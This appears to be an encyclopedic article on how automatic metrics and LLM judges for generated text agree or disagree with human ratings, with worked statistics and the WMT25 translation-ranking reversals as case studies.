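# When Automatic Metrics and Human Judgement Disagree About Generated Text, and What That Means for Claims That a Model Has Improved

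## Metrics, human ratings and how agreement between them is measured

The evaluation of generated text is the study of how well computer programs write, such as how accurate a machine translation is or how useful a chatbot's answer would be to the person who asked. People can judge this by reading, but that takes time and money, so developers use automatic metrics, which are procedures that score text without a person. Some metrics count the words that an output shares with a human-written text, while others ask a second language model to score the output. Most claims that one language model writes better than another rely on these scores, and so on the assumption that human readers would rank the models the same way.

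That assumption failed in 2025 at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition for translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers merged five automatic metrics into one score, AutoRank, on which 1 is best. From English into Japanese, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best AutoRank, 1.0, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.5. Professional translators and linguists then rated a selection of the translations from 0 to 100. Gemini averaged 85.8 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 79.9. Allowing for chance variation, Gemini ranked between second and fourth in these ratings, and Shy-hunyuan-MT between eighth and twelfth. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that much of the drop came from training, because Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it to score well on close relatives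 of two AutoRank metrics. The organisers had also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate. For the next year's competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every entry except obviously bad ones.

### How automatic metrics work

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the metric of the same name, short for bilingual evaluation understudy. The metric is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. The human translation is the reference, the text with which a metric compares a model's output. BLEU measures closeness using n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from 1 to 4, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram can match only as many times as the reference contains it. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat"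 and the output is "the" repeated seven times, this limit lowers the one-word precision from 7/7 to 2/7.

Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so BLEU multiplies by a brevity penalty, BP. With *c* for the length of the output and *r* for the length of the reference, the formula is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\min\big(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\big).$$

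Against the same reference, the output "The cat is on a mat" matches on five of its six words, three of its five two-word runs, two of its four three-word runs and one of its three four-word runs. The lengths are equal, so the brevity penalty is 1, and the score is the fourth root of 5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3, or about 0.54. Every n-gram in "Cat is on the mat" matches, so only the brevity penalty for the missing word, *e*^(1−6/5), lowers its score. This ungrammatical output therefore scores about 0.82, much higher than the grammatical one.

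Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU would misjudge single sentences like this. They pooled the n-gram counts over a whole test set before dividing, and argued that BLEU had to match human judgement only on average over many sentences, since the same errors would affect every system. They also warned against comparing scores based on different numbers of references, since one human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

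*ROUGE* (2004), short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, is a package for scoring summaries. It measures recall by dividing the number of matching n-grams by the number in the reference, rather than the number in the summary. A summary therefore loses points directly for leaving things out. Lin (2004) illustrated a weakness of the plain n-gram version with the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each contain one of its three pairs of adjacent words, so they score the same, although the second reverses who killed whom. A variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. That sequence is three words long for the first sentence and two for the second, so ROUGE-L scores the first higher.

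Metrics that count matching words give no credit for synonyms. BERTScore was designed to fix this by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that a pre-trained language model computes for each word in its context. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the metric as aligning the words of the output and the reference by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The precision, *P*, is the average similarity between each output word and its best match in the reference. The recall, *R*, is the same average taken over the reference words, and the final score is usually 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

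COMET, unlike metrics based on overlap or embedding similarity, is trained on scores that people gave to earlier translations. It is a neural network that predicts a quality score from the source text, the translation and the reference. The 2022 version was trained mainly on WMT ratings collected between 2017 and 2019. CometKiwi, a related metric, needs no reference and compares the translation with the source. Trained metrics can detect faults that no formula defines, but the ratings used to train them came from older systems and a limited set of languages.

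The newest family of metrics is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score a text or to say which of two texts is better. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) cut one to three sentences out of stories and articles, had 20 models fill the gap, and used GPT-4.1-mini to score each attempt from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence and three other qualities. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains a question and two answers, and the judge picks one or declares a tie. The order of the answers can affect the verdict, so careful users run each pair in both orders. When Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this with 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no meaningful preference for either position, while with the small model Qwen 3 8B one position won about 69% of the time.

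### How people rate text

The simplest human rating is a number on a scale. Papineni and colleagues asked 20 people to rate translations from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Some judges were more generous than others and some sentences were easier to translate, so the researchers compared systems only by the ratings the same judge gave to their translations of the same sentence.

In pairwise preference, a rater sees two outputs and picks the better one, without using a scale. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks chatbots from such choices. *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation into Chinese, found strong agreement between raters and attributed it to the choice being simpler and less ambiguous than an absolute score. However, the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems, and six systems already made 15 pairs for every source sentence. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz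 and colleagues, 2026) points out that unless every pair of models is compared equally often, a model compared mostly with strong ones looks worse than it is, and that correcting for this takes a statistical model whose output is harder to interpret than a plain average. A preference also doesn't show whether either text was good.

Error marking takes more work and gives more detail. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error in a translation, name its type and grade it minor or major, but give no overall score. A minor error generally takes off 1 point and a major error 5, so a passage with two minor errors and one major error scores −7. In English-to-Korean translation, Shy-hunyuan-MT averaged −2.5 per passage under MQM and Gemini −2.7. These scores are too close to tell apart, so the Japanese result did not hold in every language.

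Error Span Annotation (ESA) leaves out the error types and adds an overall score. The rater marks minor and major errors, then scores the passage from 0 to 100. The 2025 instructions described 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect". The Japanese ratings above are ESA scores. Marking the errors first ought to make the score more consistent, because the rater has them in mind when choosing it. WMT now uses ESA on a large scale. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors in the 2026 evaluation.

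Zouhar and colleagues tested a version of ESA that shows several translations of the same document side by side but still collects a separate score for each. This gives raters some of the ease of comparing translations while still producing scores that can be averaged. With three translations on screen, professional translators needed 53.7 seconds per passage instead of 77.8, and two raters' scores for the same text differed by 17 points on average instead of 20.

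### Agreement on single outputs and on whole models

Suppose several models respond to the same *n* inputs. Write $h_{ij}$ for the human rating of model *i*'s output on input *j*, and $m_{ij}$ for the metric's score of that output. The usual measure of how closely two sets of numbers move together is Pearson's correlation,

$$r(m,h)=\frac{\sum (m-\bar m)(h-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum (m-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (h-\bar h)^2}},$$

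where a bar marks an average. It runs from −1 through 0, no linear relation, to 1, a perfect one.

Item-level agreement, which translation researchers call segment-level, is the match on single outputs: $r(m_{ij},h_{ij})$ over all models and inputs. System-level agreement is the match between whole models. It takes each model's averages first,

$$\bar m_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} m_{ij},\qquad \bar h_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} h_{ij},$$

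and then computes $r(\bar m_i,\bar h_i)$ over the models. The two can differ enormously, as these invented scores for three models show.

| Model | Scored by | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | People | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| A | Metric | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| B | People | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| B | Metric | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| C | People | 70 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
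| C | Metric | 35 | 50 | 65 | 50 |

Across the nine outputs, the correlation between metric scores and human ratings is −0.11, so the metric is a poor guide to the quality of any single text. On input 3, it ranks model A first, while people rank it last. The errors on single outputs are large, but they add up to zero for each model, so each model's average metric score equals its average human rating and the system-level correlation is 1.

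Papineni and colleagues relied on this for BLEU, but it works only if the metric's errors have the same average for every model. If the metric scored each of model C's outputs 15 points higher, C's average would rise to 65, ahead of model B's. An error whose average differs between the models being compared is called differential bias, and a longer test does not reduce it.

Pooling all outputs in one correlation mixes easy inputs with hard ones, so a metric could do well merely by giving low scores to every output for a difficult input. Lavie and colleagues therefore compared outputs only with other outputs for the same input. The table has nine such pairs, three for each input, and the metric scores the better output higher in four of them. Real metrics also perform differently at the two levels. In Lavie and colleagues' 2025 tests, the LLM judge GPT-4.1 was among the best at ranking whole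 systems, while simple overlap metrics did better on single passages. A metric can therefore suit one task but not the other, and the metrics task at WMT (2026) reports agreement at both levels.

### Rank correlation, pairwise accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Someone choosing between models often cares only about their order. Rank correlation compares orders and ignores the size of the differences between scores. Spearman's version is Pearson's correlation computed on the ranks instead of the scores. Kendall's version is the number of pairs of models in the same order under both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

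Pairwise accuracy, an even simpler measure, is the share of model pairs in which the same model scores better on both the metric and the human ratings. Four of the English-to-Japanese systems are enough to show how it is calculated.

| System | Human average (higher is better) | AutoRank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.7 | 2.9 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 79.9 | 1.0 |
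| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.3 | 4.7 |

The four systems make six pairs. AutoRank and the raters agree on four pairs and disagree on two, Shy-hunyuan-MT versus Gemini and Shy-hunyuan-MT versus GPT-4.1. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 4/6, or 67%. Kendall's correlation is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, and Spearman's is 0.40. A random ranking would average 50% in pairwise accuracy and zero in either correlation, so 67% is only 17 percentage points above chance.

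One of the four agreements should count for little, because Shy-hunyuan-MT and DeepSeek-V3 are 0.6 points apart in the human ratings, a gap that chance could easily have produced. Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts this pair as much as any other. Lavie and colleagues used a softer version that also compares the statistical confidence in each difference under the human ratings with that under the metric scores. Across their 14 language pairs with references, the softer version gave nearly the same values as the ordinary one but separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10.

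When raters hand out labels instead of numbers, for instance "A is better" or "B is better", the natural measure is the percentage of items on which they agree. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa takes it out:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater used each label at the same rate but ignored the texts. Suppose a judge and a human agree on 85% of pairs, and each says "A" half the time. By chance, both would say "A" on a quarter of the pairs and "B" on another quarter, so $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If both raters said "A" 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.82, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17.

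Norman and colleagues report a real case close to the first calculation. On JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers, the judge GPT-oss 120B agreed with the labels 85.4% of the time and had a kappa of 0.69. They also found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers on which experts had stated preferences, goes with a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But if three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. A more likely explanation is that their agreement figure excludes the items that people called ties, while their kappa seems to include them.

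Mixing statistics can mislead in a similar way. To check their judge, Hossain and colleagues had two people rate 300 completions. They reported a kappa of 0.65 between the two people and Spearman correlations of 0.60 and 0.56 between the judge and each person, and took the small gap as support for the judge. But a judge that scored every text exactly one point higher than a person did would have a perfect Spearman correlation with that person and no exact agreement, which is what an ordinary kappa is based on. Comparing the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other would require the same statistic for both.

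### What a claim of improvement asserts

A claim that a model has improved is a claim about the difference between two models in a stated quality on stated inputs. This difference is the average of *h*(A, *x*) − *h*(B, *x*) over those inputs *x*, where A and B are the models and *h* is the quality as human raters would judge it. For English-to-Japanese translation, the difference between Gemini and Shy-hunyuan-MT, as estimated from ESA ratings, is 5.9 points in Gemini's favour. A metric score is useful evidence for such a claim to the extent that the metric's gap between A and B tracks the human one, and high scores for both models do not establish the claim.

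The inputs matter because different models have trouble with different inputs, and because some test sets are no longer hard. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes a human evaluation in which the 2024 WMT test set was nearly solved for widely spoken languages. The developers argue that because real errors are so rare, differences on xCOMET, a metric of the COMET family, depend more on which wordings the metric happens to score highly. In the Japanese case, people rated only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most, whereas AutoRank averaged over all of it. This difference probably does not explain the reversal, but a precise claim would include it.

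The quality being measured matters just as much. In the gap-filling experiment of Hossain and colleagues, with moderately detailed instructions, the large model LLaMA-3.3-70B scored higher than the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on an average of five overlap and similarity metrics, 0.375 to 0.337. Gemma-2-2B scored higher on the LLM judge's five-point scale, 3.99 to 3.65. A claim that one model is "better at filling gaps in stories" is too vague to be true or false unless it specifies whether "better" means closer to the original sentence or better as storytelling. Human ratings also depend on which quality the raters assess. Kocmi and colleagues note that raters who look for errors may give high marks to a literary translation that is free of mistakes but has lost the author's voice.

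Researchers disagree about what evidence can support a claim that a model has improved. Some hold that automatic metrics are good enough for ranking models, because their errors on single texts largely average out and they make large, repeatable tests affordable. Others would use metrics for day-to-day development but accept a claim of improvement only after people have rated the outputs. More sceptical researchers argue that human ratings depend so heavily on who does the rating, and under what instructions, that a metric's agreement with them proves less than either of the first two groups supposes. A fourth group proposes a statistical approach, which is to score everything automatically, have people rate a small random sample, and use that sample to measure and correct the metric's error.

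## The case for ranking models by automatic metric

Researchers who favour ranking models by automatic metric concede that metrics misjudge many individual texts, but they argue that a ranking depends only on averages, and that the human studies most teams can afford are too small to rank models more accurately. In a separate paper, Papineni (2002), the lead author of BLEU, wrote that developers constantly have to tell good ideas from bad ones and that past human ratings don't help them evaluate a new system, so they need evaluation that is "cheap, fast, and good".

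### How errors on single texts average out

Put the metric's scores on the same scale as the human ratings. The score of model *i*'s output on input *j* is then

$$m_{ij}=h_{ij}+b_i+e_{ij},$$

where $b_i$ is the metric's average error for model *i* and $e_{ij}$ is the rest of the error, which averages zero. Over *n* independent outputs, the typical size of the second part shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose $e_{ij}$ has a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, which makes the metric a poor guide to any single text. Over 2,000 outputs, the random part of a model's average has a standard deviation of only 20/√2000, or 0.45 points. The gap between two models has a random error of about 0.63 points, and less if the metric makes similar errors on both models' responses to the same input.

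The average error $b_i$ doesn't shrink. In a long enough test, only the differential bias, $b_A-b_B$, can therefore put the wrong model ahead.

### Bias against variance

People also make errors when they estimate a model's quality from a sample. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, treat human ratings and metrics as two ways to estimate the difference in average rating that two natural language generation (NLG) systems would receive from unlimited human ratings. Human ratings have no bias under this definition, but their average varies a lot from one small sample to the next. A metric has some bias but much less variance, because it can easily score thousands of outputs. If the bias is small, the metric can pick the better model more often than people do.

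Suppose model A is better than model B by 0.1 standard deviations of the human ratings. With *n* independent ratings of each model, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2/n}$, and A gets the higher average rating with probability $\Phi(0.1/\sqrt{2/n})$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this probability with the equivalent probabilities for two metrics that are biased against A, assuming their scores vary as much as human ratings.

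| Outputs scored per model | People | Metric with a bias of 0.06 against A | Metric with a bias of 0.12 against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 61% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 81% | 33% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 8% |

People always do better than metrics at equal sample sizes. But a team that can afford 100 human ratings per model can probably afford 10,000 metric scores, and at those sample sizes the first metric picks the better model 99.8% of the time, compared with 76% for people. Any metric with a differential bias below 0.1 will pick the better model if it scores enough outputs. If the bias is above 0.1, scoring more outputs makes the metric more likely to pick the worse model.

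Most human evaluations are small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed published human evaluations and found that 69% of the comparisons used 100 items or fewer, while 18% used more than 200. A review cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, found that only 23% of papers on text generation reported any analysis of statistical significance. Testing for significance creates another problem in small studies, because only exaggerated gaps pass. In the example above, with 100 ratings per model, a gap must reach 0.28 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. Only about 11% of such studies would find a significant gap, and all of them would either overstate the true gap of 0.1 by a factor of nearly three or more, or get its direction wrong.

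Wei and Jia tested their argument on 261 systems that translated into English at WMT between 2016 and 2019, which made 1,324 pairs. Crowdworkers and researchers had given each system between 1,312 and 5,612 ratings. To simulate repeating the evaluation, Wei and Jia resampled these data 10,000 times with replacement and recorded which system in each pair scored higher in the human ratings and on each metric. They took the most common human verdict on each pair as the truth. They divided each metric's error rate into noise in the human verdicts, variance due to the limited test set, and bias, which would remain with unlimited outputs.

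BERTScore disagreed with the human verdict on 10.2% of pairs, and bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of this. The figures for BLEU were 14.1% and 12.7 points. Longer test sets would therefore have helped little. Wei and Jia next reduced the number of human ratings and found that people made as many errors as BERTScore at about 600 ratings per system. Even an imaginary annotator who gave each translation its exact average rating would have needed 300 to match BERTScore, because a system's translations differ in quality. BERTScore would have been the better choice on average for a team planning 100 ratings per system.

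The researchers also calculated that detecting a difference of one point on the 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 ratings from this perfect annotator. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in 2019 were less than three points apart. Professional translators using the standard version of ESA needed 77.8 seconds per passage, so 10,000 ratings would take 216 hours. BERTScore differences were significant in more than half of the pairs for which the human ratings showed no significant difference. This is weaker evidence for the metric than it seems, because a metric with low variance can reach significance just as easily when it gives the wrong system the higher score.

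The figure of 600 ratings is also an average over easy and hard pairs. A second human study would err on different pairs from the first, whereas a biased metric will be wrong about the same pairs every time. Still, the result undermines the idea that "metrics are always secondary to human evaluation", as Wei and Jia put it.

### Large tests in translation and chat

In a much larger test later that year, *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), Kocmi and co-workers at Microsoft collected 2.3 million human judgements of translations and compared 3,344 pairs of systems. COMET ranked the two systems in the same order as people did in 83.4% of pairs, and BLEU did so in 74.6%. Both metrics matched the human ranking more often when people clearly separated the two systems, so many of the disagreements concerned systems of similar quality, where the human verdict was itself uncertain.

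The results support ranking models by metric only if the metric is good. BLEU ranked about one pair of systems in four differently from human judges, and COMET did so for about one in six. The study concludes that relying on BLEU alone had hindered the development of better models and led to bad decisions about which systems to release. It recommends using trained metrics like COMET, together with statistical significance tests.

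For chatbots, the best-known evidence comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and gave each a follow-up question. Six models answered them. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then chose between pairs of answers, and the people cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

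On the first question of each conversation, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 can exceed the human rate because a judge that always gave the majority's verdict would match individuals more often than they match each other. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%, where random choices would agree 33% of the time. Results were similar on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 and the public agreed on 87% of votes without ties and 64% with them.

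For ranking, averages matter more than single votes. Zheng and colleagues found that the models' win rates under GPT-4 closely followed those under human voters, and they described LLM judges as a scalable and explainable way to approximate human preferences. However, the six models ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chatbot, so most of the ranking was easy. GPT-4's agreement with human voters on single votes rose from about 70% for the most similar models to nearly 100% for the least similar.

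### LLM judges as replacement annotators

GPT-4 is long out of date as a judge, and raw agreement rates don't show when a judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares both that person's labels and the LLM's with those of the remaining annotators. It then calculates the share of items on which the LLM matches the group at least as well as the person does, and the reverse. The LLM beats the annotator if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the LLM's lower cost. This allowance runs from 0.1 for crowdworkers to 0.2 for experts. An LLM that beats at least half of the annotators passes.

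Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one LLM passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, the question set on which Zheng and colleagues had based their case. GPT-4o failed there even though it matched the majority label on 68% of items, while pairs of people agreed on 66%. The test requires positive evidence that the LLM is good enough, and three annotators and 120 items did not provide it, so the failure does not mean that GPT-4o was worse than a person.

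In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to datasets in which different people label different items. Their procedure repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's label and measures how much agreement changes, after correcting for chance. The LLM passes if the researchers can be 95% confident that disagreement has grown by no more than a tenth. They tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of LLM and dataset with a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

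In 49 of the 71 passes, the LLM's label increased agreement, so the judge was probably a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. One image dataset had known correct answers, which allowed a direct check. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But every judge failed on a dataset about persuasion and another about loneliness. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend testing the LLM on each new task before replacing people, and find that about 100 items are often enough.

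Such a check can require little labelling. For *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of how language models work internally, three graduate students labelled 50 items for each of two tasks. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did at least as well as the student it was compared with on 89% of items, against 81% for the students. Both of the study's judges passed. Passing is incomplete evidence that a judge can rank models, however, because these tests pool items without regard to which model wrote the text. A judge that slightly favours one model's outputs could still pass.

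### Repeatability, cost and speed

A formula such as BLEU always gives the same score for the same texts and settings, so other researchers can check a published result or add a new model to an old comparison. Repeating a human study means finding new raters or asking the old ones again. LLM judges are less repeatable than formulas. In tests by Norman and colleagues, some judges changed their verdicts much more often on a harder benchmark when the answers were reordered, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often. A repeatable score can also be inaccurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures both repeatability and accuracy by having two small judges score 300 responses three times each and comparing the scores with those of nine people.

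Automatic evaluation can save a lot of time. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues in which an LLM judge cut the time needed to evaluate clinical texts by 96% compared with human experts. The time saved grows with the number of comparisons. A developer choosing among hundreds of training settings could not commission a human study for each, so without a metric there would often be no evaluation at all.

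### Assumptions behind the case

The case depends on differential bias being smaller than the gap between the models. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that a judge that treats every model alike guarantees a recoverable ranking only when there are two possible scores, such as right and wrong. For example, if a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a model that is right 70% of the time scores 69% and one that is right 60% of the time scores 62%, so the better model still ranks higher.

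When answers have three levels of quality, a judge that applies the same standard to two models may still rank them wrongly. Suppose the judge scores answers worth 0 or 1 correctly but gives those worth 2 an average of 1.5. If every answer from model A is worth 1, while 55% of model B's are worth 2 and the rest 0, then B's true average is 1.1 and A's is 1. The judge gives A an average of 1 but B only 0.825, because its errors affect only B's score.

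LLM judges differ greatly in how well they rank systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges' verdicts with people's votes on about 4,000 chatbot comparisons. The median kappa between a judge's verdicts and the votes was only 0.22. Even so, two judges ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as people did, as expected if most errors average out. Another judge matched the human order on just 21 pairs, three more than expected by chance. Researchers therefore need evidence for the particular judge they use. A larger model is not necessarily better, since two low-cost judges agreed with people more than Anthropic's larger Opus and Sonnet did.

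The case also assumes that the texts resemble those on which people have already checked the metric. When Wei and Jia repeated their analysis on 17 summarisation systems, the best metrics ranked the wrong system higher in about 30% of pairs, and none came close to expert raters, however few ratings the experts gave. Zheng and colleagues found a similar weakness within chat, where GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem and used its own solution as a reference.

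Finally, developers must not have tuned the models to the metric. Past agreement shows how a metric behaves on models whose developers were trying to improve quality in general. Training a model to score higher on the metric also rewards it for any feature that the metric overrates, which increases the bias in that model's favour. Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall in the Japanese human ratings is a likely example.

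## The case for requiring human evaluation

Researchers who require human ratings before they accept a published claim of improvement can grant that metric scores agree with human ratings on average and are useful in daily development. They object that this agreement was measured on past systems, while a claim of improvement is nearly always about a new one.

### Why past agreement may not carry over

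Each system has its own average metric error, the *b*ᵢ of the previous section. A validation study shows how much this error varied among the systems in the study. Applying that result to a new system assumes that it resembles those studied. But developers usually publish because they have done something differently, and the metric may score that difference incorrectly.

This reasoning also explains why a metric can be good enough for development. Two versions of one system that differ in a single setting probably share most of their bias, so the differential bias is small and the gap in metric scores is close to the real gap in quality. Systems built in different ways share less bias, so the metric can misstate the gap between them by more.

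Wei and Jia's results seem to count against this view, since a study with 100 human ratings per system picks the wrong system more often than BERTScore does. Defenders of the view can reply that error in a small human study is easier to detect. The spread of the ratings shows how uncertain their average is, so researchers reporting such a study honestly would say they found no clear difference. A metric's bias can't be detected from its scores alone.

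### Early reversals in translation and summarisation

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn complained that conference papers routinely claimed better translation based on BLEU scores, without showing any example translations. They argued that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a real improvement.

Part of their argument was mathematical. If an output has *k* words and *b* of its adjacent word pairs match the reference, it consists of *k* − *b* blocks, which can be arranged in (*k* − *b*)! orders without breaking a matching pair. The earlier example "The cat is on a mat" has six words and three matching pairs, so it has 3! = 6 such orders. One of them, "mat a the cat is on", gets the same BLEU score as the original, about 0.54. An output with 20 words and ten matching pairs has more than 3.6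 million orders that score at least as well as the original, and people would find most of them unreadable.

They also found reversals in practice. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation by NIST, the US standards agency, judges scored translations for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the original content they conveyed. The entry that the judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. Unlike the others, it was produced with help from people who spoke only English. With it included, BLEU explained 14% of the variation in the systems' adequacy scores and 0.2% of the variation in fluency. Without it, BLEU correlated much better with the judges' scores. In a second comparison, of French-to-English translation, BLEU greatly underrated Systran, a commercial program built on hand-written rules, against systems that had learned from the statistics of translated text.

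Callison-Burch and colleagues considered BLEU suitable for tracking small changes to one system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways, but not for comparing systems with very different designs.

Twelve years later, Reiter (2018) reached a similar conclusion from a much wider body of evidence. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter judged them by the standards medical researchers use to decide whether a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, is close enough to the outcome that matters, such as survival. The evidence supported BLEU as a diagnostic tool for developers of translation systems, but not its use on other kinds of text, on individual outputs or to test scientific hypotheses, which include published claims that one method beats another.

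Prompting, a new way of building summarisation systems, then produced a reversal. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3, which received only an instruction to summarise, with BRIO, a model trained on existing news summaries, and T0, a model trained on many tasks. For each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles, three people chose the best and worst of the three summaries. By majority vote, with ties allowed, GPT-3's summary was the best for 58% of the CNN articles and BRIO's for 36%. For the BBC articles, GPT-3's was the best for 57%, T0's for 30% and BRIO's for 20%.

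BRIO did better on the metrics. On an older set of CNN articles with reference summaries, GPT-3 scored about 7 points lower on ROUGE-L, out of 100. BRIO, unlike GPT-3, had learned to write in the style of those references, so ROUGE partly measured imitation of a style that readers did not especially want. The human and metric comparisons used different articles, so they don't strictly test ROUGE. But readers' preference for GPT-3 was large on both news sites, and GPT-3 also scored lower on metrics that don't count matching words.

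### The two WMT25 rankings

WMT's 2025 competition offers a larger and more recent test, because the organisers published a metric ranking in August and a human one later. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that the metric ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to pick one, a practice that can inflate scores. They released it only to help participants write their papers, and said that the human ranking would supersede it.

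For most languages, AutoRank combined two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, with the trained metrics MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi. The organisers put each metric on a common scale by subtracting the median score and dividing by the difference between the best score and the 25th percentile. They then averaged the five results for each system and rescaled the averages so that the best of *N* systems got 1 and the worst got *N*. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had shown that these metrics work, they used only chrF++, which mainly counts the character sequences that an output shares with a reference.

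The human results followed in November. The table shows some of the largest changes in position between the automatic and human rankings. Each position is a system's place among the 18 in that language pair that have both an AutoRank and human ratings. The table leaves out Maasai, where even the human translation averaged 9.6 out of 100.

| Translation from English into | System | Position by AutoRank | Position by human rating | Human average |
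|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | Wenyiil | 2 | 16 (tied) | 1.4 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 15 | 2 | 74.0 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 12 (tied) | 3.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | IRB-MT | 17 | 6 | 51.9 |
| Japanese | In2x | 2 | 12 | 77.8 |
| Bhojpuri | ONLINE-B | 4 | 14 | 67.2 |
| Chinese | Claude 4 | 12 | 3 | 86.9 |

Egyptian Arabic had the most serious reversals. Leaving out ties in the human averages, the 18 systems make 150 pairs, and AutoRank matched the human ranking on 60 of them, or 40%, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Kocmi and colleagues note that metrics of the CometKiwi type would probably miss this error, because their input usually doesn't specify the target language. The three raters treated it as a near-total failure and gave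 nine systems averages below 4. They also agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.96 on a set of translations that all three rated.

The metrics agreed with human judgement much more often on the other language pairs. Across all 16 pairs, AutoRank and the human averages put the same system ahead in 78% of about 2,460 comparisons, again excluding ties. Apart from Egyptian Arabic, agreement ranged from 61% for Maasai to 91% for Icelandic. The organisers had already excluded most systems with low metric scores, so the remaining comparisons were harder than average.

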